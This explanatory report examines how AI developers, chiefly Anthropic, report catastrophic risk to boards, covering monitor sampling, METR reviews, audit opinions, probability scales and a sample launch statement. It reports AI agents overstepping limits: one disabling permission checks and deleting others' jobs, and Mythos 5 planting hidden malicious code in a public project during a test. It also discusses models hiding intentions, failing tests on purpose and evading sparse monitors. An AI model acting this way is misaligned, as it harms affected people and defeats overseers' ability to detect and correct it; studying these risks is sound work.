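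If a monitor checks a random 25 percent of a model's actions and detects every harmful one in that sample, the model would need to take 11 harmful actions before the monitor had a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. At a sampling rate of 0.2 percent, the model would need to take about 1,500. According to the blog, the cyber incidents behind the higher August rating all happened in the group sampled at 0.2 percent.

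Some activity had no monitoring at all. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. If so, this was an honest mistake, which the August rating doesn't cover either.

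Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. Monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters.

Claim 7 is about whether the list of eight pathways is good enough, and the main evidence is that Anthropic thought carefully and found no others that mattered. thezvi argues that a company can't judge its readiness for surprises by its readiness for eight dangers it has already planned for. It would learn more by testing its defenses against dangers it hadn't considered when designing them. It could ask outsiders for scenarios and check, before making any changes, how many its existing safeguards would stop.

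### What depends on Claim 1

Claim 1 is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately get around the methods it uses to watch, test and restrain them. The claim doesn't fill in any factor in the equations, but Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. For example, the fact that nobody saw pervasive misalignment in earlier models is good evidence that there was none only if those models couldn't have hidden it. Claims 3, 4, 5 and 6 all use this kind of reasoning to some degree.

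An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that pervasive misalignment exists, a 1 in 10 chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50 percent chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 20,000. If models can hide their intentions, reassuring test results are weaker evidence, so the chance that the misalignment exists might be 1 in 50. Monitors would also work less well, so safeguards might fail 90 percent of the time. The risk would then be about 1 in 560, or 36 times as high.

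Both factors worsen together because they share a cause. A company that is 90 percent confident in Claim 1 should weight the two cases by that confidence, which gives a risk of about 1 in 4,400. Four-fifths of that risk comes from the 10 percent chance that Claim 1 is wrong.

Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that its models do badly in tests of their ability to reason secretly, keep things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose when to misbehave. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that a model with strong covert capabilities might fail such tests on purpose. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation would help, and in April the company mentioned a limited amount of interpretability work, which examines what happens inside a model.

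METR (2025) raised a version of this doubt about the pilot report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't have made obvious. It considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, so it became only slightly less confident that the risk was low. The argument from limited abilities weakens as models become more capable.

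Outside evidence from 2026 mostly supports Claim 1. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that recent incidents at several companies left plenty of evidence in the models' written reasoning and in computer logs, and that current models still seem fairly bad at concealment. The known incidents are a biased sample, because they exclude any that were hidden well enough to go unnoticed. Rein also recommends that companies protect their recording systems as security-critical, in case a model tries to tamper with them.

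Even if a model can't hide its actions, someone still has to review them. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during three cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. It had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, so the evidence had been in the company's records for about seven months.

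Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring about the past, but Claim 5 requires Anthropic to notice an attempt in time to limit the harm. thezvi doubts the company would notice in time, since it began looking for these incidents only after similar events at OpenAI.

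Some safeguards would still work if Claim 1 failed, because they don't depend on reading a model's intentions. Examples are limits on how much data can leave the company's servers and a rule that two people must approve access to the model's files. A board could ask which of the safeguards behind Claim 5 would still work, and count only those as offsetting doubts about Claim 1.

### Why the August rating rose

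The main reason for the higher rating was a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in late July. The institute asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations.

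In the most serious case, a model tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It hid the code inside a real bug fix and used a second account to approve the change. The institute counted 19 such actions across all the models, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by an OpenAI model.

Anthropic's report was supposed to cover events up to July 15, so the company could have left the test incident for the next edition. Instead, it included the incident and raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", although it hadn't yet read the transcripts. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it was less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes the change as a higher estimate of the risk, prompted by recent cybersecurity incidents. Both descriptions are fair, but a director would ask different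 questions depending on which one they read.

Raising the estimate was sound because, by Ord and colleagues' formula, lower confidence in an argument means a higher overall risk, even when the argument still leads to the same figure.

The step from the claims to "very low" also has a problem, because Claim 8 already puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", as thezvi points out. Total risk can't be lower than the risk from one source, so it couldn't have been "very low" even if Anthropic had been certain about everything else. Anthropic's "very low" rating seems to have applied only to the covered pathways.

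Bloomfield and Rushby recommend suspending any claim affected by a serious doubt until someone has investigated the doubt. Anthropic used a higher rating instead, which is a workable stopgap if someone records what would settle the doubt. The company published its assessment of the incident on October 23, ten weeks after the report. A board would have needed a record that Claim 2 was awaiting this assessment, with a date to reconsider the claim.

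### Likelihood and confidence in one word

The August change from "very low" to "low" shows why a rating alone isn't enough. A reader can't tell from it whether the models became more dangerous or Anthropic became less sure. The company might respond to greater danger by restricting the models, and to greater uncertainty by first reading the transcripts. Anthropic explained its reasons, but readers had to find them in 186 pages of text.

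Anthropic had already used a better format. In February it rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) said, separately from its risk rating, that it was "moderately confident" in two of its main supporting points. A similar entry for August might read: "Our best estimate is that the risk is very low. We are less confident than in April because we haven't reviewed nine test runs in which Mythos 5 acted against real targets. Until we have, we are reporting the risk as low."

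The argument for a single-word rating is that readers will shorten a longer one anyway, and a cautious label is safer to repeat than an optimistic one with a forgotten caveat. But a company that raises its risk rating whenever it is unsure will end up giving the same rating to a well-understood small risk and a poorly understood one.

Even a one-word risk rating can be ambiguous. Anthropic's February summary table rated the risk from automated research "very low", but the section on that risk called it "low for the time being". The security blog treats the August rating of "low" as no change, but anyone comparing it with February's table would see an increase.

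February's ratings also covered two quantities: the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other companies' models, and the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A director should ask which one a rating describes. The added risk can be small because competitors sell something equally dangerous, so a company could truthfully report a small added risk while the whole industry was becoming more dangerous.

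### METR on automated research

METR's most detailed public objections concern the February report's section on automated research. Highly capable models could speed up research so much that power shifts suddenly between countries or people lose control of AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet fully automate AI research, and that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability were already too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

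METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. The most important question in Anthropic's employee survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Employees who put the chance at 1 percent or at 45 percent would have given the same answer, so sixteen answers of "Unlikely" can't support a risk rating of "very low".

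Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with people who gave worrying answers can correct only answers that were too high, so if some of the other 11 had also misread the question, nobody would have found out.

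The wording could have influenced answers too. Anthropic named the survey after the threshold it was trying to rule out, and the label on the table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was also skeptical that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. In its earlier experiment, experienced software developers believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. This suggests that such judgments are unreliable, but not that Anthropic's staff underestimated Opus 4.6, because the developers had overestimated how much AI helped them.

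METR's other objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. METR argued that the danger Anthropic described doesn't require full automation, because research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR also objected that Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields, such as biology. METR thought AI research probably would be automated first, but wanted evidence for it.

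METR accepted the "very low" rating based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the original report. In terms of a board's register, Anthropic had placed the risk under "argued" before it had the evidence to do so. The conclusion turned out to be well supported, but the directors couldn't have known that from the section they received.

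The review is expected to lead to one correction. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but it told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR prepared an updated review on the understanding that Anthropic would fix this, dropping one significant and one minor objection but keeping its main criticisms. It also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "below 1 percent", and direct measures of how fast AI research is moving.

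METR sent Anthropic both versions of its review on April 27, more than seven weeks after starting. By then some customers had been using Mythos Preview for nearly three weeks, and the review didn't apply to that model. An outside review that takes two months can easily cover a model the company has already surpassed.

In June METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure. In August Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in February's summary table.

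In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had described the threshold in April as roughly a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and it reworded the definition again before the August report. A model can cross a warning threshold while the risk is still low, since the threshold is meant to give the company time to prepare. A board therefore needs separate entries for the risk, which METR judged to be low, and the threshold, which METR's review left unresolved.

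### What the reviewers could see and publish

METR's later review drew on much more evidence, but the public can check less of it. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to put it together.

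Earlier reviews had different terms. In the spring, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, but it didn't do so or redact anything. It could also veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes also reported no redactions, and said that Anthropic's feedback hadn't changed their conclusions.

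A reviewer who sees only one document may be able to publish the full review but may not know what the company left out. A reviewer with wide access to internal evidence can find such omissions, but if the published review is heavily redacted, readers may have to take its conclusions on trust. Directors should be able to avoid both problems, because a company has no competitive reason to hide evidence from its own board. They can ask for METR's unredacted findings and for the passages Anthropic removed from its public report, some of which describe specific weaknesses in its monitoring.

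### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's reports attract detailed criticism partly because they disclose so much. thezvi disputes several of the August claims but also writes that Anthropic disclosed alarming information it didn't have to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind organize their public safety statements around capability thresholds and usually give no overall rating of the remaining risk.

OpenAI first decides whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" capability level in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI therefore publishes a capability level and a judgment that the safeguards are sufficient. It can apply a level as a precaution when it can't rule the capability out, as it did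 with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Axios reported in August that the company was slowing its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

Google DeepMind compares its models with "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds, such as those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. Its safety case on scheming went further, but may have been only exploratory research.

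Thresholds have some advantages over "low". A company can define them before it tests a model, an outsider can check whether the model has crossed them, and staff know from the result what to do next. But a director can't tell from "below the critical level" how close the model is to that level or how good the test was, or from "sufficiently minimized" how much risk remains. Anthropic also uses thresholds, and METR's November review shows that people with access to the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed one.

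A director at OpenAI or Google DeepMind could take the largest risk that the company considers sufficiently controlled and ask for the three factors Anthropic used in August. For the chat website, these would be the chance that the model can seriously help novices, the expected harm if it can, and the share of that harm that the filter and account reviews would not prevent. If the company has never estimated one of these factors, it should say so in the entry.

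## Writing the statement for directors

Suppose the company behind the chat website wants to launch a new model with the 40-claim safety case, in which 34 claims are argued, 4 are compensated and 2 are unresolved. The company estimates the yearly chance of a serious incident at between 5 and 100 in 10,000. It could report this to a board committee in several formats.

| Format | What the committee would read | What speaks for it |
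|---|---|---|
| Single rating | "The risk is low." | Everyone remembers it, and it has no caveat to lose when people repeat it |
| Rating with a confidence level | "The risk is low. We have little confidence in that estimate." | Directors can tell a well-understood risk from a poorly understood one |
| Numerical range | "Between 5 and 100 in 10,000 a year" | Directors can compare it with a limit |
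| Auditor-style opinion | "We can't give an opinion, because nobody has tested the model with laboratory software." | It gives an overall verdict and the reason for it |

The single rating is the weakest of these formats, as Anthropic's ambiguous change from "very low" to "low" in August showed. The others all have track records in other fields.

### The four audit opinions

A company's accounts come with an auditor's opinion, which is usually "unmodified", or clean. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish edition of an international standard, sets out three other kinds. The auditor chooses among them based on whether the accounts contain errors or evidence is missing, and whether the problem is "pervasive" or affects only part of the accounts.

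| Opinion | When an auditor gives it | What it could mean for the chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The auditor has enough evidence and finds no error large enough to matter | The evidence supports every claim that the launch depends on |
| Qualified | An error or a lack of evidence matters, but its effects are limited | The safety case holds except for one named gap, such as a few customers nobody has vetted |
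| Adverse | The auditor has enough evidence, and it shows pervasive errors | Reviewers have shown that the top claim is false, because testers regularly get past the filter |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence, and any undetected errors could be pervasive | Reviewers can't tell whether the top claim is true, because the model may have failed its tests on purpose |

Ratings don't distinguish an adverse opinion from a disclaimer. The company has to fix the product after an adverse opinion, but after a disclaimer it has to find better evidence or hold back the product, which may turn out to be fine.

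Under the definition of "pervasive", a problem with a single item still counts if that item could represent a substantial proportion of the whole. Suppose one of the website's two unresolved scenarios, a user connecting the model to laboratory software, accounts for up to 95 of the 100 in 10,000. The reviewer would have to disclaim an opinion because of the possible harm, even though a count of claims would show only 1 gap in 40 and lead to a qualified opinion. If the company switched off the laboratory connections, the other unresolved scenario would add at most 1 in 10,000, and a qualified opinion would be enough.

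An auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report because, IAASA explains, the clean opinion would contradict the overall one. Directors need to see which parts of a safety case are sound, so a company shouldn't copy this rule exactly. But it should put the overall verdict first and not use the 34 argued claims to soften it.

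If management restricts what an auditor can examine, and the restriction is likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must ask management to lift it. If management refuses, the auditor must tell the board and look for other ways to get the evidence. If those fail and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must resign where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise issue a disclaimer. An AI evaluator who can't see the monitoring records could follow the same steps, including telling the directors if management refuses access.

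The standard also allows for an "extremely rare" case in which the auditor has enough evidence about each uncertainty separately but can't form an opinion because the uncertainties might interact. Such cases may be more common in AI safety, where one hidden ability could undermine several claims at once.

The audit opinion format has two limits. Auditors compare accounts with detailed accounting rules, and frontier AI has no equivalent. Directors also can't tell from an opinion how likely harm is. A reviewer could give a clean opinion on the claim that a risk is below 1 in 100 a year, and a director who remembered only the word "clean" might think the product was safe.

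### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reports likelihood and confidence separately. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the method in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They then combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". A confidence level is a judgment about the evidence, and readers shouldn't treat it as a probability.

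Likelihood has its own scale, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities. US intelligence analysts use a similar scale from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
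| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

A director who knows one scale could easily misread the other. An 85 percent chance is "very likely" to an intelligence analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an outcome with a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

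Neither scale works well for rare catastrophes. The chat website's whole range, from 5 to 100 in 10,000, falls within "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale, and the ICD 203 scale has no term for probabilities below 1 percent. A company that used either scale's terms would hide a twentyfold difference in risk.

The IPCC's rules for choosing how precise to be are more useful. Authors should give a full probability distribution where they can. Where they know less, they might give a range, an order of magnitude, or only the direction of a change. If they understand a process poorly or can't measure it, they describe the evidence and the level of agreement, without assigning a confidence level. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. If the company couldn't set an upper limit on the risk from laboratory connections, it could report "limited evidence, low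 agreement" without a number.

ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Under this rule, the company might write: "A serious incident this year is very unlikely (at most 1 in 100). We have low confidence in that estimate, because nobody has tested the model with laboratory software." The directive's other rules would also suit a report to directors. Analysts must give their main message first, identify the assumptions their argument depends on, and explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong. Where appropriate, they also list what would change their judgment.

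Experience with the two scales has been mixed, however. A paper from the National Intelligence University (completed in 2019, released in 2024), which teaches US intelligence staff, describes years of confusion about confidence levels. Agencies disagreed about the criteria for "high", "moderate" and "low", and most reports seemed to settle on "moderate". Senior officials had trouble with sentences that contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. The 2015 rule separated the two, but the confusion continued.

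The paper attributes part of the problem to the idea of judging likelihood and confidence separately, because both depend on the same evidence. In its example, an analyst writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but has low confidence in this judgment. The paper calls this combination nonsensical because such poor evidence can't justify "almost certainly". For the same reason, a company with little confidence in its evidence can't report that a risk is almost certainly negligible.

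Analysts don't always use the official scale either. A Cipher Brief contributor who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments says only a tiny percentage of them used it, and calls the scale restrictive and cumbersome.

A company could keep the distinction without the second scale by giving a numerical range to show how uncertain it is, followed by a sentence about which missing evidence makes the range so wide. A director can work out what to ask for from "nobody has tested the model with laboratory software", but not from "low confidence".

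### How people interpret probability words

The IPCC publishes a table defining its probability words, but readers don't seem to interpret the words accordingly. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. One group read sentences from IPCC reports with no guidance. A second group could look at the IPCC's table whenever they liked. A third read sentences that included the numbers, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". The third group's interpretations were the closest to the IPCC's intended meanings and varied the least.

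The table helped much less. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving people the table only slightly reduced the mismatch. People also tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the work with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One sentence in the study said that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. According to Fordham University, a small minority took this to mean a probability of more than 90 percent, as the IPCC intended, and the vast majority put it at around 70 percent. Adding numbers to the sentences doubled the rate at which people correctly interpreted the most extreme terms.

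The website's directors will be reading about extreme probabilities, where readers misunderstood probability words most. A glossary at the back of the board papers would probably help about as little as the IPCC's table did, so the company should put a number beside every probability word it uses.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Managers may worry that a wide range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower.

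On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 when the text didn't mention uncertainty, 4.31 when it expressed the uncertainty as a range, and 3.51 when it did so in a sentence. The drop with the range was small enough that it could be due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the figures didn't fall with the range, but it fell slightly with the sentence.

Across the first four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal warning by 0.55. In the fifth, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9 percent, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as that estimate with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. Those who saw the range recognized that the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did.

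Van der Bles and colleagues also found that adding only "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect on how uncertain people thought a number was, so "an estimated 1 in 2,000" won't warn a director that the figure is uncertain. Doubling the width of a range made no clear difference either, perhaps because people had nothing to compare it with. The company can give directors a comparison by putting the board's own limit beside the range.

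Later findings are mostly consistent with this. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about the statistic that about 17 percent of people in their seventies with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding the range, 10 to 34 percent, lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Warning that the number was uncertain without quantifying the uncertainty lowered trust in both.

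A risk estimate for a board is a forecast, and people may judge forecasts differently from facts. Kerr and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 2,309 people in the UK. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Again the range caused no significant loss of trust. But they cite another team's study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number did.

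The participants in these experiments were BBC readers and members of online survey panels, not directors. They had no decision to make and couldn't question the people who produced the figures. The ranges they saw were also much narrower than the website's, whose upper end is 20 times its lower end. The closest evidence about senior decision-makers is probably the complaints from US officials, which were about confidence levels rather than ranges.

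Trust is also an incomplete test of a format, because directors should trust a figure less when it is uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues accept that this is reasonable. Their experiments are most useful for answering managers who leave out a range to protect their credibility, since the ranges reduced trust only slightly and the vague warnings reduced it more.

### A one-page statement

The statement below is for an invented model, Larch 2, which the company wants to offer on the chat website. It opens with a recommendation, as ICD 203 would require, and uses the same denominator throughout so directors can compare the figures.

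**Decision sought.** Management asks the committee to approve the launch of Larch 2 on February 15, with connections to laboratory software switched off.

**Scope and date.** This statement covers the version of Larch 2 finished on January 12, when used through the chat website. It is based on evidence up to January 26, 2027. It doesn't cover other products, later versions or use by staff. A serious incident is one that kills at least 100 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

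The board's limit is a 10 in 10,000 chance of a serious incident per year. The risk estimates leave out any danger that nobody has listed.

| Category | Claims | Scenarios | Yearly chance of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued | 34 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Compensated | 4 | 3 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Unresolved | 2 | 2 | 1 to 96 in 10,000 |
| Total with laboratory connections | 40 | 10 | 5 to 100 in 10,000 |
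| **Total without them (recommended)** | 39 | 9 | About 5 in 10,000 |

**What is unresolved.**

1. A user could connect the model to laboratory software. Nobody has tested whether this would help a novice make a biological weapon. It could add up to 95 in 10,000. The website has blocked these connections since January 20, and testers confirmed that the block works.
2. Forty business customers have contracts that prevent staff from reviewing their accounts, and nobody has vetted these customers. This could add up to 1 in 10,000. The company expects to finish vetting them by March 15.

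If the company hasn't retested a safeguard that it uses in place of a missing safety argument by the safeguard's expiry date, the company will close the website to new users.

| Danger | Safeguard | Tested result | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice splits a weapons project into innocent-looking questions | Staff review account histories | Missed about 17% of attempts last quarter, including outages | March 31 |
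| Someone asks for weapons help in a language the filter handles badly | The website translates each request into English before filtering it | Missed 6 of 100 test requests | April 30 |
| Someone uses the model to attack many computer systems at once | Each account has a daily limit | Testers got around it in 1 of 20 attempts | April 30 |

The most important assumption is that nobody can reach the model except through the filter. Management thinks there is a 1 in 200 chance that this is false, in which case the yearly chance of a serious incident is about 100 in 10,000. The estimates above allow for this possibility.

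Reviewers disagree about this assumption. The outside auditor puts the chance that it is false at 1 in 20, because the latest attempt to break in lasted only a week. Using the auditor's estimate would raise the recommended launch's risk to about 9.5 in 10,000, just inside the limit.

Management will withdraw this recommendation if anyone finds another route to the model, or if the account reviews fall more than two days behind. Specialists will test the laboratory connections in April. If they find no meaningful help, management may ask to switch the connections on.

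### The same facts in one sentence

Management could instead have told the committee that "85% of risk is assured; residual risk is low." It could have defended this statement without inventing data, because 34 is 85 percent of 40 and "low" has no fixed meaning.

| Words | Fault |
|---|---|
| "85%" | This is the share of claims that are argued. The argued share of the estimated risk is at most 20 percent. |
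| "of risk" | A director will assume that the other 15 percent is a small remainder, but it could include almost all of the estimated risk. |
| "is assured" | The sentence doesn't identify who reached this conclusion, which version of the model they examined, or when. |
| "residual risk" | The remaining risk depends on three safeguards that expire by the end of April. The sentence also ignores dangers that nobody has listed. |
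| "is low" | The word has no number beside it. With laboratory connections on, the top of the range is ten times the board's limit. |

The sentence also leaves out the option of switching off one feature, which lowers the top of the range from 100 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000. A committee that has read only "low" has no reason to ask about that feature, so it is left to approve or reject the whole launch.

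The auditor's objection is also missing, and it matters more than most of the 40 claims. Management estimates that the chance of another route to the model adds 0.5 in 10,000 to the risk (1/200 of 100), while the auditor estimates that it adds 5 in 10,000. That difference nearly doubles the risk of the recommended launch. If the chance were above about 1 in 18, the total risk would exceed the board's limit, so directors might reasonably pay for a longer break-in test before they vote.

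Even an accurate percentage can mislead, depending on how it is framed. Barrett and colleagues advise companies to state the chance of harm, because stating the chance of safety may encourage people to take more risks. They cite medical research in which patients were more willing to accept a drug when told it had a 90 percent chance of causing no side effects. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both figures. For example, "six of the 40 claims are not argued" and "85 percent are argued" are both true, but the first is more likely to make a director ask which claims are missing an argument.

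### When directors want a single answer

Directors may object that they have to vote yes or no, perhaps within ten minutes, and that a page of categories and ranges leaves them to do management's job. A manager could also use the detail to avoid blame after an accident, by pointing out that the page mentioned the danger. The trouble US officials had with confidence levels suggests that more information doesn't always help senior readers.

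This objection is much weaker if the statement makes one recommendation but sets out the support for it in parts. Auditors, for example, give one opinion and explain it in a separate section. Bloomfield and Rushby want each evaluation to end with a "sentencing statement", in which the evaluators describe their understanding of the system, assess the safety case and give their decision on deployment. They also argue that nobody can reduce confidence in a safety case to a single measurement. These positions are compatible because evaluators have to give one decision, however many reasons they have for it.

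The Larch 2 statement presents directors with one decision. A director who trusts management can stop reading after the first paragraph, but one who wants to check the recommendation can see that it holds on both management's figures and the auditor's, and that it would not hold if the laboratory connections were on.

Barrett and colleagues propose relying more on a diagram, with separate indicators for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the level of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence, plus some clarifying text. In their example, the numerical confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why. The diagram could work well on a slide, but its four indicators wouldn't show that one feature causes most of the possible risk, so the statement would still need to describe the unresolved items in writing.

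Busy directors may read only the recommendation, which management writes. The company can test for this. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing such material in randomized trials with its intended audience, and keeping the people who wrote it out of the feedback rounds. The company could recruit 40 directors from other firms, give half of them the one-page statement and half the one-sentence version, and take the papers away after ten minutes. It could then ask each director how they would vote, how high the risk might be and what nobody has tested. Directors who saw only the sentence could not name the laboratory connections. If most of those who saw the page can't name them either, the company should rewrite the page before its own board meets.

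## Accepting unresolved risk and reporting it to regulators

Management wants the committee to approve Larch 2 although nobody has tested the connections to laboratory software or vetted 40 business customers. The directors can respond differently to each of these unresolved items.

| Choice | What it could mean for Larch 2 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Never offer laboratory connections | Users lose a feature that may be harmless |
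| Delay | Launch only after the April tests | The tests may not settle the question |
| Limit deployment | Launch now with the connections off | Someone has to keep checking that the limit works |
| Accept with conditions and an end date | Let the 40 customers use the model until March 15 while staff vet them | Extending the date is easier than finishing the work |
| Ask for outside review | Have independent biologists examine the connections | It takes weeks, and management may choose the reviewers |

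Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person or body to proceed with a stated residual risk. If the company launches without such a decision, the public faces the same risk, but nobody has taken responsibility for it.

Setting an end date makes some risks small enough to accept, but not others. The 40 customers could add as much as 1 in 10,000 a year. If that risk is spread evenly, they add less than 0.1 in 10,000 in the 28 days between the launch and March 15. The laboratory connections could add as much as 95 in 10,000 a year. Leaving them on for the six weeks from the launch to the end of March could add about 11 in 10,000, which alone could exceed the board's limit for the whole year.

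If nobody can estimate a risk, the directors have no figure to accept, but they can still limit the possible damage. For example, they could offer the feature to 20 vetted laboratories for a month, with staff ready to switch it off within an hour.

A committee that considers items one at a time can also accept too much risk in total. Suppose the board's limit of 10 in 10,000 covers the whole company, and six other products each have an accepted item that adds 1 in 10,000. Each item looks tolerable alone, but with Larch 2's 5 in 10,000 the total is 11 in 10,000, which is over the limit. The committee needs to keep a running total as well as decide on each item.

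Competition is a serious argument against one developer halting all development on its own, but it hardly applies to switching off one feature for two months. Managers may still object that delay only helps less careful competitors. Anthropic makes this argument in its policy, reasoning that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

### Who is senior enough to accept a risk

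The US military decides who may accept a risk by how large the risk is. Under a standard called MIL-STD-882E, engineers rate each hazard low, medium, serious or high, according to its severity and probability. Defense Department policy then specifies who may accept it:

| Rating | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The program manager, who runs the project |
| Serious | A program executive officer, who oversees several projects |
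| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a military service or defense agency |

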